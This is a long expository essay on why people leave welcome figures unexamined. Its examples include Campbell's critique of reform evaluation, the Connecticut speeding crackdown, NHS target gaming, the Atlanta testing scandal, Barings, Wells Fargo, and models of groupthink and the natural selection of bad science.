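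In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends checking unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones. He argues that scientists rightly spend more time on an observation their theory can't explain than on one it predicted, and that a person who finds a real flaw in contrary evidence can reasonably give that evidence less weight.

This defence works only if people remember what they left unchecked. Someone who examines ten bad results, finds flaws in six, and accepts ten good results without checking has not learned that the good ones are sounder. The original confidence also needs a sound basis. A manager may be 95% sure of a programme because of a run of good figures that nobody examined, and then use that confidence to justify examining only the bad ones. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political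 Beliefs*, call it debatable whether scientists' habit of picking apart unwelcome findings is rational, but add that the habit lets weak hypotheses survive longer than they should.

Hahn and Harris (2014) examine what psychologists mean by bias, and argue that unequal treatment of evidence does not establish it without a standard of accuracy for comparison. Self-interest is easier to identify when what people want differs from what they expect. Renner, in *Biased Reasoning*, studied 590 people at a real cholesterol screening in Berlin. They stated what result they expected, received their true result, and rated its accuracy on a seven-point scale:

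| First result | Expected | Unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Bad | 5.9 | 5.2 |

People doubted their results when the news was both bad and unexpected. Neither wishes nor expectations alone can explain this, because people didn't doubt bad news they had expected, and they doubted surprisingly good results less than surprisingly bad ones. Renner points out that earlier laboratory studies of medical tests may not have separated the effects of wishes and expectations, since most of their participants probably expected to be healthy. That criticism applies to Ditto and Lopez's test-strip study.

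The first card experiment by Dawson and colleagues is better evidence for self-interest than the stereotype experiment, because chance decided which students the claim threatened, and the students had no earlier evidence about emotions and early death. In the stereotype experiment, a woman who drives well already has evidence against the claim that all women are bad drivers. Dawson and colleagues cite other studies in which people solved the puzzle more often when they had learned beforehand that the rule was probably false.

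One could compare how a manager reacts to a surprising rise in a metric and to a surprising fall of the same size. A manager guided only by expectations would investigate both. One could also show the same figures and background to a colleague whose pay doesn't depend on them. If the colleague asks for a check and the manager doesn't, self-interest becomes a more likely explanation.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

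The card experiments used undergraduates who took part for course credit and would never see the claim again, so there is little reason to expect the same percentages among hospital managers. Professional routines, auditors and colleagues with different interests may catch what one person overlooks, although colleagues may share the same stake. But the experimenter had told the students to test a claim, and a manager with a good quarterly figure usually has no such instruction. The experiments may therefore understate how often people leave a welcome number unexamined.

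Renner's screening is closer to real life, since people learned facts about their own health and many acted on them. Half of those who got bad news at the first visit later reported a healthier diet, compared with 26% of those who got good news. But her sample is limited to people who came back for a second test six months later, fewer than half of the 1,487 who came to the first.

At the second visit, people who got bad news rated its accuracy at 5.8 if it agreed with their first result and 4.9 if it didn't. People who got unexpectedly good news also doubted it more when it conflicted with their first result. Only people who had expected good news and got it accepted it just as readily when it contradicted their first result.

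A manager whose metric rises on schedule is in much the same position as these last patients. People at work expect a rise because of plans and targets, so a welcome result is often also an expected one, and nobody is prompted to check by surprise or disappointment. The bug at Bing raised revenue per user by over 30%, which was bound to look odd. If it had raised revenue by a forecast 1%, it would have been more likely to go unnoticed.

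## Public programmes whose sponsors cannot afford a bad result

Sponsors of public programmes usually predict the rise publicly before the programme begins. In his 1969 paper *Reforms as Experiments*, Donald Campbell partly blamed this habit for how seldom governments learn whether their reforms work. Politicians argue for a reform as though it were certain to succeed, but the problems are hard and the means are modest, so many reforms achieve less than their sponsors promised. If an honest evaluation is favourable, it only confirms what the sponsor has already told everyone, so v in the inequality is close to zero. If it is unfavourable, it proves the sponsor wrong, so L is large.

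Vague results are safer for administrators. Without firm figures or a fair comparison, they keep some control over what people say about the programme, and critics have less evidence if it fails. Campbell adds that the records an evaluator needs can also reveal whether the people in charge are efficient and honest, so even an administrator with a good programme may prefer to keep those records private.

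Pritchett's advocates decide whether to pay for a trial while they are still trying to win over the public. Campbell's administrators have already made the promise and would have to take it back. (His remedy was for politicians to commit themselves to solving a problem instead of to one particular solution.)

### Advice for trapped administrators

Campbell calls administrators "trapped" when their political position requires a favourable result, whether or not it is true. He offers them ironic advice on how to get one.

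Sponsors who need a good result can collect grateful testimonials. Participants tend to be polite about a programme, and those who put a lot of time into it want to think it helped. Campbell expects the warmest answers when people give their names and reply directly to the person who treated them, especially if that person will still have influence over their lives. Asking about feelings instead of checkable facts, and letting the agency choose whom to ask, also makes the answers more favourable. Even a randomly chosen control group doesn't solve this problem, because people usually know whether they received the programme.

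Another method is to confound selection with treatment by comparing people who would have done well anyway with people who would not. This is easy for a university, whose students are already more able and better connected than average. It takes more care in a remedial programme, where participants start out worse off than most people and a casual comparison makes the programme look useless or harmful. For such a programme, Campbell suggests comparing those who complete it with those who drop out.

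Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 young people enrol on a job-training course that has no effect on their chances of finding work. Half of them are conscientious and have a 70% chance of getting a job, and the other half have a 40% chance. If 40 of the conscientious half finish the course and only 10 of the others do, 32 of the 50 who finish will find work, compared with 23 of the 50 who drop out. The course therefore appears to raise employment from 46% to 64%. Campbell notes that the administrator could also exclude anyone who dropped out because they had found a job. If 8 of the 23 left for that reason, the rate among the remaining dropouts falls to 15 out of 42, or 36%.

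Campbell also suggests starting the programme in the worst year and the worst place, so that regression to the mean improves the figures. He thinks this is probably the most common form of self-deception in research on social reform. An administrator can do it without being cynical, because the worst year is also when the public most wants something done.

### The Connecticut speeding crackdown

A record 324 people died on Connecticut's roads in 1955, and Governor Abraham Ribicoff began an unusually severe crackdown on speeding. The next year 284 people died. Ribicoff announced that the state had saved 40 lives, a 12.3% reduction in deaths, and called the programme "definitely worthwhile".

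Campbell and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross put these two years into a series from 1951 to 1959, which showed that a change of about 40 deaths from one year to the next was not unusual in Connecticut. The fall of 40 was the largest in the series, but three other falls were nearly as large, and two of those came before the crackdown. Deaths had also risen by more than 40 in both 1953 and 1955.

The rise in 1955 was the most striking change in the series, and it probably caused the crackdown. Governors are most likely to act after an unusually bad year, when some improvement is likely anyway. If a typical year had 290 deaths, for example, and half of any departure from that figure carried over to the next year, a year with 324 deaths would be followed, on average, by one with 307. In that case, 17 of the 40 lives would have been saved without the crackdown. The real share is unknown, because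 Campbell didn't have a long enough run of figures to estimate it.

Other changes may also have reduced deaths in 1956, such as unusually dry weather or more drivers buying seat belts. Campbell looked for evidence on each plausible alternative explanation instead of giving up on the data. Four comparable states also had fewer deaths that year, so part of Connecticut's fall probably came from something all five states shared, such as the weather or safer cars.

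The longer series also contains evidence in the governor's favour. Before the crackdown the death toll went up and down, and afterwards it did not rise in any year up to 1959. Connecticut's death rate had been climbing relative to the other four states before 1955, and from 1956 it fell faster than theirs. A statistical test on the monthly differences between Connecticut and those states showed a significant change in trend. Licence suspensions for speeding jumped, which confirms that the police and courts did get tougher. Campbell concluded that the crackdown had some effect beyond regression to the mean. It probably saved lives, but fewer than 40 in its first year.

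It also had harmful effects that the governor's figure left out. More of the drivers with suspended licences were arrested for driving anyway, and judges may have become more willing to acquit.

Ribicoff got his figure of 40 lives saved from the most obvious comparison, this year against last year, which happened to make him look good, so he did not have to manipulate anything. Campbell praises Ribicoff's integrity in enforcing an unpopular policy. He also admits he was tempted to pick a less touchy example, and says that criticising a lesser man in this way could have cost social scientists a powerful ally.

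A bad number is less dangerous to an administrator who has predicted it. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, he also reformed the way officers recorded crime, and he predicted that reported petty thefts would rise as a result. They rose sharply, while recorded homicides, which are harder to omit, barely changed. Campbell thinks Wilson had little choice but to change the recording system, because resentful officers could otherwise have made crime appear to surge by recording complaints they used to ignore.

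### When the overseer gains from the same number

Ribicoff was reporting on his own programme. In a larger system, someone usually supervises the people who produce the figures and could ask the questions they avoid. A good overseer keeps the chance of exposure (q in the inequality) high, but overseers may have promised the same improvement themselves.

Tony Blair's Labour Party made shorter hospital waiting lists one of its five main pledges in the 1997 election. From 2001 his government gave each English health service organisation, or "trust", a rating of zero to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers of trusts with poor ratings risked losing their jobs. In *Gaming in targetworld*, Hood (2006) used documents and interviews with senior officials to examine how the British government ran its targets. He found that the central managers put few resources into checking performance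 data, took reported gains at face value and had no coherent strategy against gaming.

The reported gains were impressive. Bevan and Hood set them beside what outsiders had found:

| Target | Reported result | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments: no patient there longer than four hours | Share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | For 2004/05, official figures put 96% within four hours; 77% of patients in a survey said the same |
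| Ambulances: reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Some trusts managed only 40% in 1999/2000; even the worst managed nearly 70% in 2002/03 | Inspectors found signs that a third of trusts had "corrected" their response times |
| Hospital admission: nobody waiting over 12 months by March 2003 | Almost nobody was | Spot checks in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 of 41 trusts, and deliberate misreporting at 3 |

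Waits in emergency departments probably did get shorter, though not to the level that trusts reported. The share of surveyed patients who said they had spent less than four hours there rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% two years later. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but that should affect both surveys about equally. But some hospitals brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while the government was measuring them. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed those ambulances in reaching other people.

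The number of calls an ambulance trust answers at each minute should fall gradually as the time gets longer. At some trusts, it spiked at eight minutes instead, which strongly suggests that someone had changed times of between eight and nine minutes to meet the eight-minute target. The trusts also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%.

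Trusts could adjust waiting lists by simpler means. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported that nine trusts had altered their lists improperly, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Four trusts found the problem themselves, but in the other five it was discovered only after pressure from outsiders. At one hospital, managers met the target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

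Besides the main regulators, about twenty other bodies supervised some part of the English health service. But none of them systematically audited the performance figures, many of which came from the trusts that the government was rating. Central units checked whether the data were complete and consistent, and evidence of gaming mostly turned up by accident. Bevan and Hood compare this with Soviet industry, where supervisors shared the factories' interest in the success indicators and so tolerated or even encouraged gaming.

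Hood's findings make the suspicion of a "Nelson's eye" game more plausible, because the findings concern what officials did and not just a gap in the audit system. The officials' motives may still have been innocent.

### Did the targets really cut hospital waits?

Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine. The economist Carol Propper and her colleagues found a way to test part of it. England and Scotland had shared a health policy until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own health service. It chose not to copy England's combination of strict targets, published results and threats to managers' jobs. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of the English policy as

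(England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

This removes the effects of anything that influenced both countries equally. It assumes that waits in the two countries would otherwise have changed in the same way.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, estimated that the policy cut the proportion of people on the waiting list who had waited over six months by about 20%, and the proportion who had waited over a year by about 60%. The size of the effect differed between published and unpublished figures, but all three data sources showed a fall.

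Hospitals may have manipulated their waiting lists to meet the target. To avoid relying on those lists, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, looked at patients whom hospitals had admitted and counted the days between the decision to admit them and their admission. Marking a patient as temporarily unavailable paused the count for the official target but did not shorten this interval. The average wait fell by 13 days relative to Scotland, and the wait at the 90th percentile, which one patient in ten exceeded, fell by 55 days.

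They also looked for damage elsewhere and found little. Non-emergency admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, and emergency admissions did not fall. Death rates within 30 days of admission fell relative to Scotland, for patients overall and for heart attack patients.

Hospitals did manipulate their lists to some extent. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each English hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would miss the target unless it treated them that quarter. When this share rose by one percentage point, the average hospital admitted about 40 more patients that quarter, but it also removed around 14 more from the list and suspended around 8 more. The researchers think these removals and suspensions were either better management of the lists or too limited to affect patients' health overall. They acknowledge that their measures of quality are crude and cover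 only people who received treatment, which leaves out any patient who was wrongly removed from the list and never admitted.

Propper's results can be reconciled with Bevan and Hood's because the strongest evidence of false figures concerns ambulances and emergency departments, while Propper and colleagues studied waits for non-emergency admission. The officials who took the gains in those waits at face value seem to have been mostly right, but they could not have known it at the time. The first of these studies came out in late 2007, more than six years after the first target fell due, and it was possible only because Scotland had followed a different policy.

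### The Atlanta schools

In Atlanta, warnings did reach the people in charge. Pupils in Georgia's public schools took a yearly multiple-choice test that helped decide whether their school was making enough progress under federal law. Atlanta's scores rose for years, and *Report Details ‘Culture of Cheating’ in Atlanta Schools* (Samuels, 2011) describes how the district came to look like a spectacular success.

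In June 2011, three investigators working for Georgia's governor reported that staff had cheated on the 2009 test at 44 of the 56 schools they examined (Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*). They named 178 educators, including 38 principals, and 82 of the 178 confessed. Some teachers had pointed to the right answers or told children to look at a question again. At other schools, staff had erased wrong answers and filled in correct ones.

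The investigators started from an analysis of erasures. A testing company had counted how often pupils' answers had been changed from wrong to right, and flagged any class more than three standard deviations above the state average, a level that ordinary variation should rarely produce. More than a fifth of classes were flagged at 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools, compared with 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of Georgia. At Hutchinson Elementary, the share of flagged classes fell from 47% in 2009 to 1.6% the next year, when state monitors were present.

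The district had many earlier warnings. The first person to report cheating to the investigators had told his superiors about it months before. They quickly cleared the people he accused and reprimanded him, and Wilson and colleagues say this was not an isolated case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2011) says it had questioned some schools' scores more than two years before the investigators reported. In July 2009, the Governor's Office of Student Achievement's *Comprehensive audit report* (2009) identified six Georgia schools, two of them in Atlanta, for investigation because of large gains on a summer retest. The erasure analysis followed in February 2010.

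The district then carried out its own inquiry, but Governor Sonny Perdue rejected it and appointed the special investigators. They concluded that officials had been hiding information about the tests since at least 2006. According to the Journal-Constitution, they accused the head of human resources of ordering the destruction of early, damaging drafts of an outside lawyer's report on Deerwood Academy, one of the two schools in the 2009 audit. By then, people in the district had gone beyond failing to examine a gain; they knew the explanation and were hiding it.

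Those who gained from the scores ranged from classroom teachers to the superintendent. Teachers who confessed at one school said they had cheated to keep their jobs. Their principal, who was under pressure to meet targets himself, had told them exactly how many pupils needed to pass. The investigators did not find that he had cheated, but they held him responsible for the false results because he failed to supervise the test. Another principal had a background in statistics and understood the erasure figures, but still refused to believe that anyone had cheated after hearing that teachers had confessed. The principal of Hutchinson gave teachers a form asking them to explain their erasures, but when investigators asked for the replies, she said she hadn't kept them.

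Michael Bowers, one of the investigators, recalls in Balch & Bingham's *Georgia Press Association* (2012) that the city's business leaders were delighted to see scores rise each year, "with no questions asked". He also says the school board provided little oversight, and he blames the district's leaders most.

Beverly Hall, the superintendent, and her senior staff accepted praise for the results but, according to Wilson and colleagues, refused responsibility for anything except success. Hall's deputy, who oversaw classroom teaching, told the investigators that she should not be held responsible for cheating in those classrooms. The investigators replied that this might be a defence to a criminal charge but was an absurd idea of leadership.

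The district's chief lawyer said that one of her main duties was to provide Hall with "deniability". In the earlier calculation, deniability keeps the loss on exposure at L instead of K, the larger loss for someone who knew. The investigators denied Hall that advantage by concluding that she and her senior staff "knew, or should have known" about the cheating, a finding that holds them responsible without establishing how much each knew. Hall denied wrongdoing and died in 2015 without standing trial.

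## Firms where everyone up the line is paid on the same number

Atlanta's teachers, principals and superintendent all gained from the same test scores. Many firms set up pay this way on purpose. A trader's bonus depends on the profit the trader reports, the manager's on the desk's profit, and the chief executive's on the whole company's profit. This should make everyone want the company to do well, but if a reported profit is false, everyone who could question it also benefits from it.

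Suppose a trader reports a false profit of £10 million at a bank that pays out half its profits in bonuses. The report adds £5 million to the bonus pool. A manager who asks where the profit came from will annoy a star trader and, if the profit proves false, take £5 million from colleagues and superiors. Most of the benefit of asking goes to shareholders, who will probably never hear about it.

The figure also looks better supported as it moves up the firm. Suppose four levels of management would each have a 25% chance of spotting the false profit if they checked it independently. The chance that at least one of them would spot it is 68%. If only the lowest level checks and the other three trust its work, the chance is 25%, but the board still sees a figure that four levels have approved.

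### Bénabou's model of groupthink

People sometimes put their own savings into a business whose figures they never questioned, and bonuses don't explain why. Employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its shares, and most never moved their money out. In *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou (2013) suggests that such people really believe the good news.

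In his model, the members of a group work on a joint project and all receive the same news about it. If the news is bad, each member can accept it and stop working, or explain it away and carry on. People enjoy looking forward to a good future and hate dreading a bad one, so denial is comforting. But it also leads them to put effort into something that isn't worth it.

The temptation to deny bad news depends on what colleagues do and on who bears the losses. Bank staff who sell ordinary mortgages in a mild recession still do the bank some good. If they ignore the bad news and keep working hard, everyone is better off, which makes the news easier for their colleagues to accept and so limits denial. But if they keep buying assets that could bankrupt the firm, they endanger everyone's job and pension. The more of them are in denial, the worse the truth is for anyone who faces it, and the more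 tempting it is to join them. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". Everyone in the model sees the same news, so nobody is copying better-informed colleagues.

His central condition says when the same group could settle into either realism or denial. With different letters from his, let

- p be the chance that the project is sound,
- G the value of a sound project to each member,
- D the damage to each member if everyone carries on with an unsound one,
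- w the share of each member's result that depends on colleagues' work.

Both outcomes can sustain themselves, for people who care about hope to a certain degree, if

(1 − p)(G + D) < wD

The right side is the damage that colleagues in denial will do, which a member can avoid facing by joining them in denial. The left side is how much habitual denial reduces the comfort, because people who always explain bad news away can never be quite sure that good news was good.

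Suppose p = 0.8, G = 10, D = 5 and w = 0.9 (invented figures again). In a group of realists, everyone stops work after bad news, so a member who accepts it expects 0. A member who believed the news was good would expect 10, so the comfort of denial is 10. In a group of deniers, a member who accepts the news expects to lose 4.5 through the others' mistakes. A member who joins them in denial expects the average result, 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, so the comfort of denial rises to 11.5. Someone who needs a comfort of at least 11 to choose denial would face facts in the first group and avoid them in the second.

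The condition holds here because 3 is less than 4.5. If only half of each member's result depended on colleagues, the right side would fall to 2.5 and the condition would fail. Collective denial is therefore most likely in close-knit firms where each member's result depends heavily on colleagues and members can't easily leave.

In the model, workers tend to adopt their manager's attitude to bad news more than the reverse, because an over-optimistic manager can put them out of work, while workers who try too hard do the manager little harm. They may stop asking about a number the boss believes in without being told to. Once everyone has committed themselves, a dissenter who raises the bad news can only make colleagues miserable, so they refuse to listen. Yet when denial does damage, the group would be better off on average if it had agreed beforehand to protect dissenters.

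Bénabou knew of no formal study of motivated thinking in a whole firm. The nearest evidence he cites is a 2012 study by Cheng and colleagues of managers who packaged mortgages into securities. Compared with property lawyers and analysts covering other industries, these managers were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble and slower to sell when prices fell, so they probably did not secretly expect a crash. But they may have become overconfident after years in a booming trade, without picking up the belief from colleagues.

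### Barings

Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, collapsed on 26 February 1995. Nick Leeson had joined its futures business in Singapore in 1992 as general manager and head trader. He reported large profits from arbitrage, which means buying a contract on one exchange and selling the same contract for slightly more on another. A trader who holds both sides risks very little, but the profit on each trade should be small because competitors soon close the price gap. According to The Independent, Leeson once reported a profit of £10 million in a single week. If the gap averaged a twentieth of one per cent, that profit would have required £20 billion of purchases.

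The Singapore unit's net profit had risen from S$2 million in 1992 to S$20 million in 1993, and Euromoney's *Why Barings was doomed* credits this rise with "protecting Leeson from outside interference". But he was losing money and hiding it. According to Chancellor of the Exchequer Kenneth Clarke's summary of the official inquiry to Parliament (Hansard, 1995), the hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and stood at £827 million after the collapse.

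Barings paid out half its profits in bonuses every year. The Independent calculated that recognising Leeson's losses in 1994 would have wiped out almost all of that year's profit, and with it a bonus pool of £100 million. Leeson stood to receive £450,000. Peter Norris, who ran the investment bank, would have received £1 million in March 1995 if the bank had kept up its profits. He told a committee of MPs that they were wrong to suggest the bonus had affected his conduct.

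Leeson ran both the trading and the back office, which settled and recorded the trades, so he could hide a loss from the people who should have found it. In 1994 Barings' internal auditors recommended taking the back office away from him, but Barings didn't do it. Even the auditors treated the profit as something to protect. They worried in their report that Leeson might leave for a competitor, which "would speed erosion" of the unit's profitability, as The Independent quotes it.

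Managers in London could have discovered the truth by asking why a business that was supposed to carry almost no risk needed so much money. Instead, they sent funds to Singapore without checking the requests. They seem to have believed they were lending clients more than £300 million against only about £31 million of collateral, yet the credit committee never formally reviewed the loans. The Bank of England, which supervised Barings, relied on the managers' explanation of the profits. The inquiry thought this reasonable, but the managers benefited from those profits.

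The Dutch group ING bought Barings for £1, and ten directors were later banned from running companies. The University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties* describes the case against three of them. The judge found that nobody had ever objectively assessed Leeson's trading, despite its unusually high reported profits, and banned the three for between four and six years. In 2003 another judge found that the Singapore firm of Deloitte & Touche had negligently audited the unit's accounts for 1992 and 1993. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)* notes that the court also reduced the damages because Barings had contributed to its own losses.

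The Independent quotes Norris himself as saying that "critical faculties were less engaged than they might have been", and that this was "because there were profits". Together with the auditors' fear of losing Leeson, this is the best evidence that the profits themselves discouraged people from asking questions. The judge in the directors' case, however, blamed serious incompetence, and Clarke said that nobody at Barings had accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities in 1994. That kind of confusion could have left a reported loss unexamined too.

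### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, tracked how many accounts, cards and other products its average customer household held. Executives quoted this cross-selling figure to investors as a sign that customers wanted more of the bank's services. Branch employees' bonuses, and sometimes their jobs, depended on meeting sales targets. Many employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. At a Senate hearing in 2016, Senator Elizabeth Warren calculated that chief executive John Stumpf's shares had gained more than $200 million in value during the scandal, though cross-selling was only one influence on the share price.

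Wells Fargo's independent directors investigated its sales practices after regulators fined the bank $185 million in September 2016. Their lawyers held 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents for the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). Internal investigators had already counted 63 cases of sales gaming in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. The bank later fired about 5,300 employees over five years for improper sales practices.

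The firings reassured Stumpf because they affected only about 1% of the staff each year. But that figure included only the people the bank had caught, and the bank replaced them with others who had to meet the same targets. If staff were cheating to keep their jobs, the continued firings were a reason to examine the targets.

The directors said that Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, "did not like to be challenged or hear negative information". According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself*, they also accused her of keeping the number of firings from the board. Hiding a figure differs from the sincere denial in Bénabou's model because it suggests that she understood what the board might conclude from it. The directors criticised Stumpf for being "too slow to investigate". Tolstedt refused an interview, and her lawyers rejected the findings.

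The directors had a stake in these conclusions. One of the four who led the investigation chaired the board's risk committee, and a firm that advises shareholders had recommended voting against 12 of the bank's 15 directors. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) calls such investigations "nominally" independent. According to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*, the directors said they first learned of the 5,300 firings when regulators announced the fine. That claim helped them, but it also raises the question of why they had not asked for the number, since the press had reported pressure on branch staff as early as 2013.

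Later proceedings support part of the directors' account. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations, and the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission found that the bank had misled investors about its cross-selling. Tolstedt pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination. When the directors published their report, they also took back $28 million of Stumpf's pay and $47 million of Tolstedt's.

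### Facebook's Potential Reach

Advertisers planning a Facebook campaign see an estimate, called Potential Reach, of how many people their advertisement could reach. A larger estimate may persuade them to spend more, and they can't check it because only Facebook has the account data. In 2017 an industry group, the Video Advertising Bureau, claimed that in every American state the estimate was higher than the population, according to MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Class-Action By Advertisers Over Inflated Metrics*.

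Two advertisers sued Facebook, now called Meta, after one had spent about $1 million on its ads and the other $379. They allege that Facebook knowingly overstated its estimate of how many people an ad could reach by counting duplicate and fake accounts as people, and that staff had known of complaints since September 2015. Their court filing, which became public in 2021, quotes an internal message in which a product manager describes the resulting income as "revenue we should have never made". According to the filing, Facebook rejected a proposal to remove duplicate accounts from the estimate because of the effect on revenue.

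If the advertisers are right, some employees did ask why the number was so high, and the company left it alone because correcting it would have cost money. Facebook replied that the advertisers had picked the quotations to suit their case, and that Potential Reach is a free planning estimate not used for billing. The messages are evidence, but one side in a lawsuit chose them. The alleged gain also went to the company as a whole and, unlike the bonuses at Barings, has no established link to any manager's pay.

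The courts have so far ruled on who may sue together, and none of these rulings found that Facebook had deceived anyone. A district judge allowed the advertisers to bring a class action, a single case on behalf of many people, in March 2022. In *DZ Reserve v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the class of advertisers seeking damages but set aside the approval of a second class, which wanted a court order against the company. One of the three judges partly dissented. The Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's appeal in January 2025, so the advertisers could go on seeking damages as a group.

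### Hindsight and undetected fraud

Barings and Wells Fargo are famous because they ended badly. Clarke told Parliament that anyone could criticise the Barings managers with hindsight, and that the managers had never imagined they might be playing a part in so large a deception. Some people also have an interest in calling a fraud obvious. Maitland Chambers' *Barings PLC (In Liquidation) & anor v Coopers & Lybrand (A Firm)* explains that when Barings' liquidators sued its auditors, the auditors argued that Leeson's record was so incredible that a competent bank would have investigated it. The auditors would have to pay less the more obvious the fraud had been to Barings.

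Suppose 1,000 managers each receive a surprisingly good figure, 20 of the figures are false, and 90% of managers ask no questions, whether their figure is true or false. The managers will accept 18 false figures and 882 true ones without question. A collection of scandals contains only the 18. It would look the same if the managers had fixed salaries and never thought to ask, so it can't show that a bonus made them less curious.

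The cases are more useful as examples of warnings that people could see at the time. The auditors at Barings objected to Leeson's double role months before the collapse, and investigators at Wells Fargo counted cases of gaming more than ten years before the fine. But large firms also receive many warnings that no scandal follows, and we can't tell how many by looking only at scandals.

Bénabou cites a broader study of mutual funds by Choi and Lou (2010), who did not choose funds because they ended badly. They measured a manager's confidence by how far active trading moved the portfolio away from the market index. Managers traded more actively after a year in which they beat the market, but did not cut back after a year in which they fell behind. A manager who asked whether luck explained the good year should have been more cautious, and high past returns did predict worse risk-adjusted performance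 later. Fund managers have both money and pride at stake, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It attributes 17% of detections to employees, 13% each to the media and industry regulators, 10% to auditors and 7% to the SEC. Employees are often better placed to see what is happening than auditors and the SEC, whose job is to look.

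Of the employee whistleblowers identified by name in the study, 82% said that after speaking up they were fired, quit under pressure or saw their duties change significantly. Financial rewards seem to offset some of this risk. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care also differs from those industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

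Counting detected frauds can't show how many stay hidden. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists estimated this from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, in 2002. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and regulators, investors and journalists examined them more closely. If these companies had been no more prone to fraud than others, any extra frauds found among them would normally have gone undetected. For example, if investigators find fraud at 9% of the former Andersen clients and 3% of similar companies, they normally catch at most a third of it, since even the closer examination probably missed some.

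The economists' actual estimate was also about a third. They calculated that about 10% of large US public companies are committing securities fraud in an average year, with a range of 7% to 14%. The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were typical, which is questionable given the auditor's reputation, though the economists found no sign that those clients were unusually prone to fraud.

In the earlier inequality, q was the chance that others would expose a false gain. For securities fraud, this research puts it at roughly one in three, even though fraud is illegal and regulators, journalists and investors look for it. The chance is probably lower for a false gain that breaks no law, such as a lucky year that a manager reports as skill. The fraud studies don't cover such gains or record how many managers saw a suspicious number and chose not to ask about it.

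## Science: competition that favours those who do not check

Managers who see a suspicious number and say nothing have made a choice, even if they hardly notice it. Unexamined gains can also become common without such a choice, if people who check their work carefully lose jobs to people who don't. This can happen in science, where a university that can't easily judge whether a researcher's findings are true can still count the papers, and journals prefer papers that report an effect to papers that report none. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites figures showing that evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, the French national research organisation, had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

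### The natural selection of bad science

Smaldino and McElreath simulate 100 laboratories whose scientists never cheat. The labs test hypotheses, of which 10% are true, and in the main runs every lab detects a true one 80% of the time. The labs can differ in effort, e, which runs from 1 to 100 and covers everything a lab does to avoid false positives (results that support a false hypothesis). Two formulas describe what effort does:

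chance of starting a study in a given time step = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e

false-positive rate = 0.8 / (1 + 0.2e)

So careful labs make fewer mistakes but also run fewer studies. Journals in the model publish every new positive result and no new negative ones. For labs that test only new hypotheses, the formulas give these averages:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 time steps | False papers among them |
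|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 2.8 (36%) |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 13.8 (69%) |
| 1 | 67% | 68.0 | 60.0 (88%) |

The least careful lab even publishes more true findings than the most careful one (8 versus 5), because it runs more studies and misses no larger a share of the true effects. Anyone who judges the three labs by how many papers they publish will think it is by far the best.

At the end of each time step, the program picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten again, and the one with the most credit for its publications founds a new lab, much as a successful professor's students go on to run their own. The new lab inherits its parent's effort, with an occasional small random change. All the labs start with an effort of 75, but over a million time steps effort falls to a low level and false findings come to outnumber true ones. This happens without any lab deciding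 to check less, because labs that happen to check less publish more, and so more of the later labs descend from them.

Replication, which means repeating a published study to see whether the result holds, slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it, even when Smaldino and McElreath made conditions very favourable to it. In their model, journals published every replication, a replication earned half the credit of a new finding, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort still fell to its minimum when half of all studies were replications.

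This happens because each new lab copies the highest-scoring of ten labs. With enough replication, careful labs earn more on average, since careless ones get caught more often, but the highest totals belong to careless labs that were lucky. A lab that has published five false findings, each with a 10% chance of failing a replication, has a 59% chance of never being caught.

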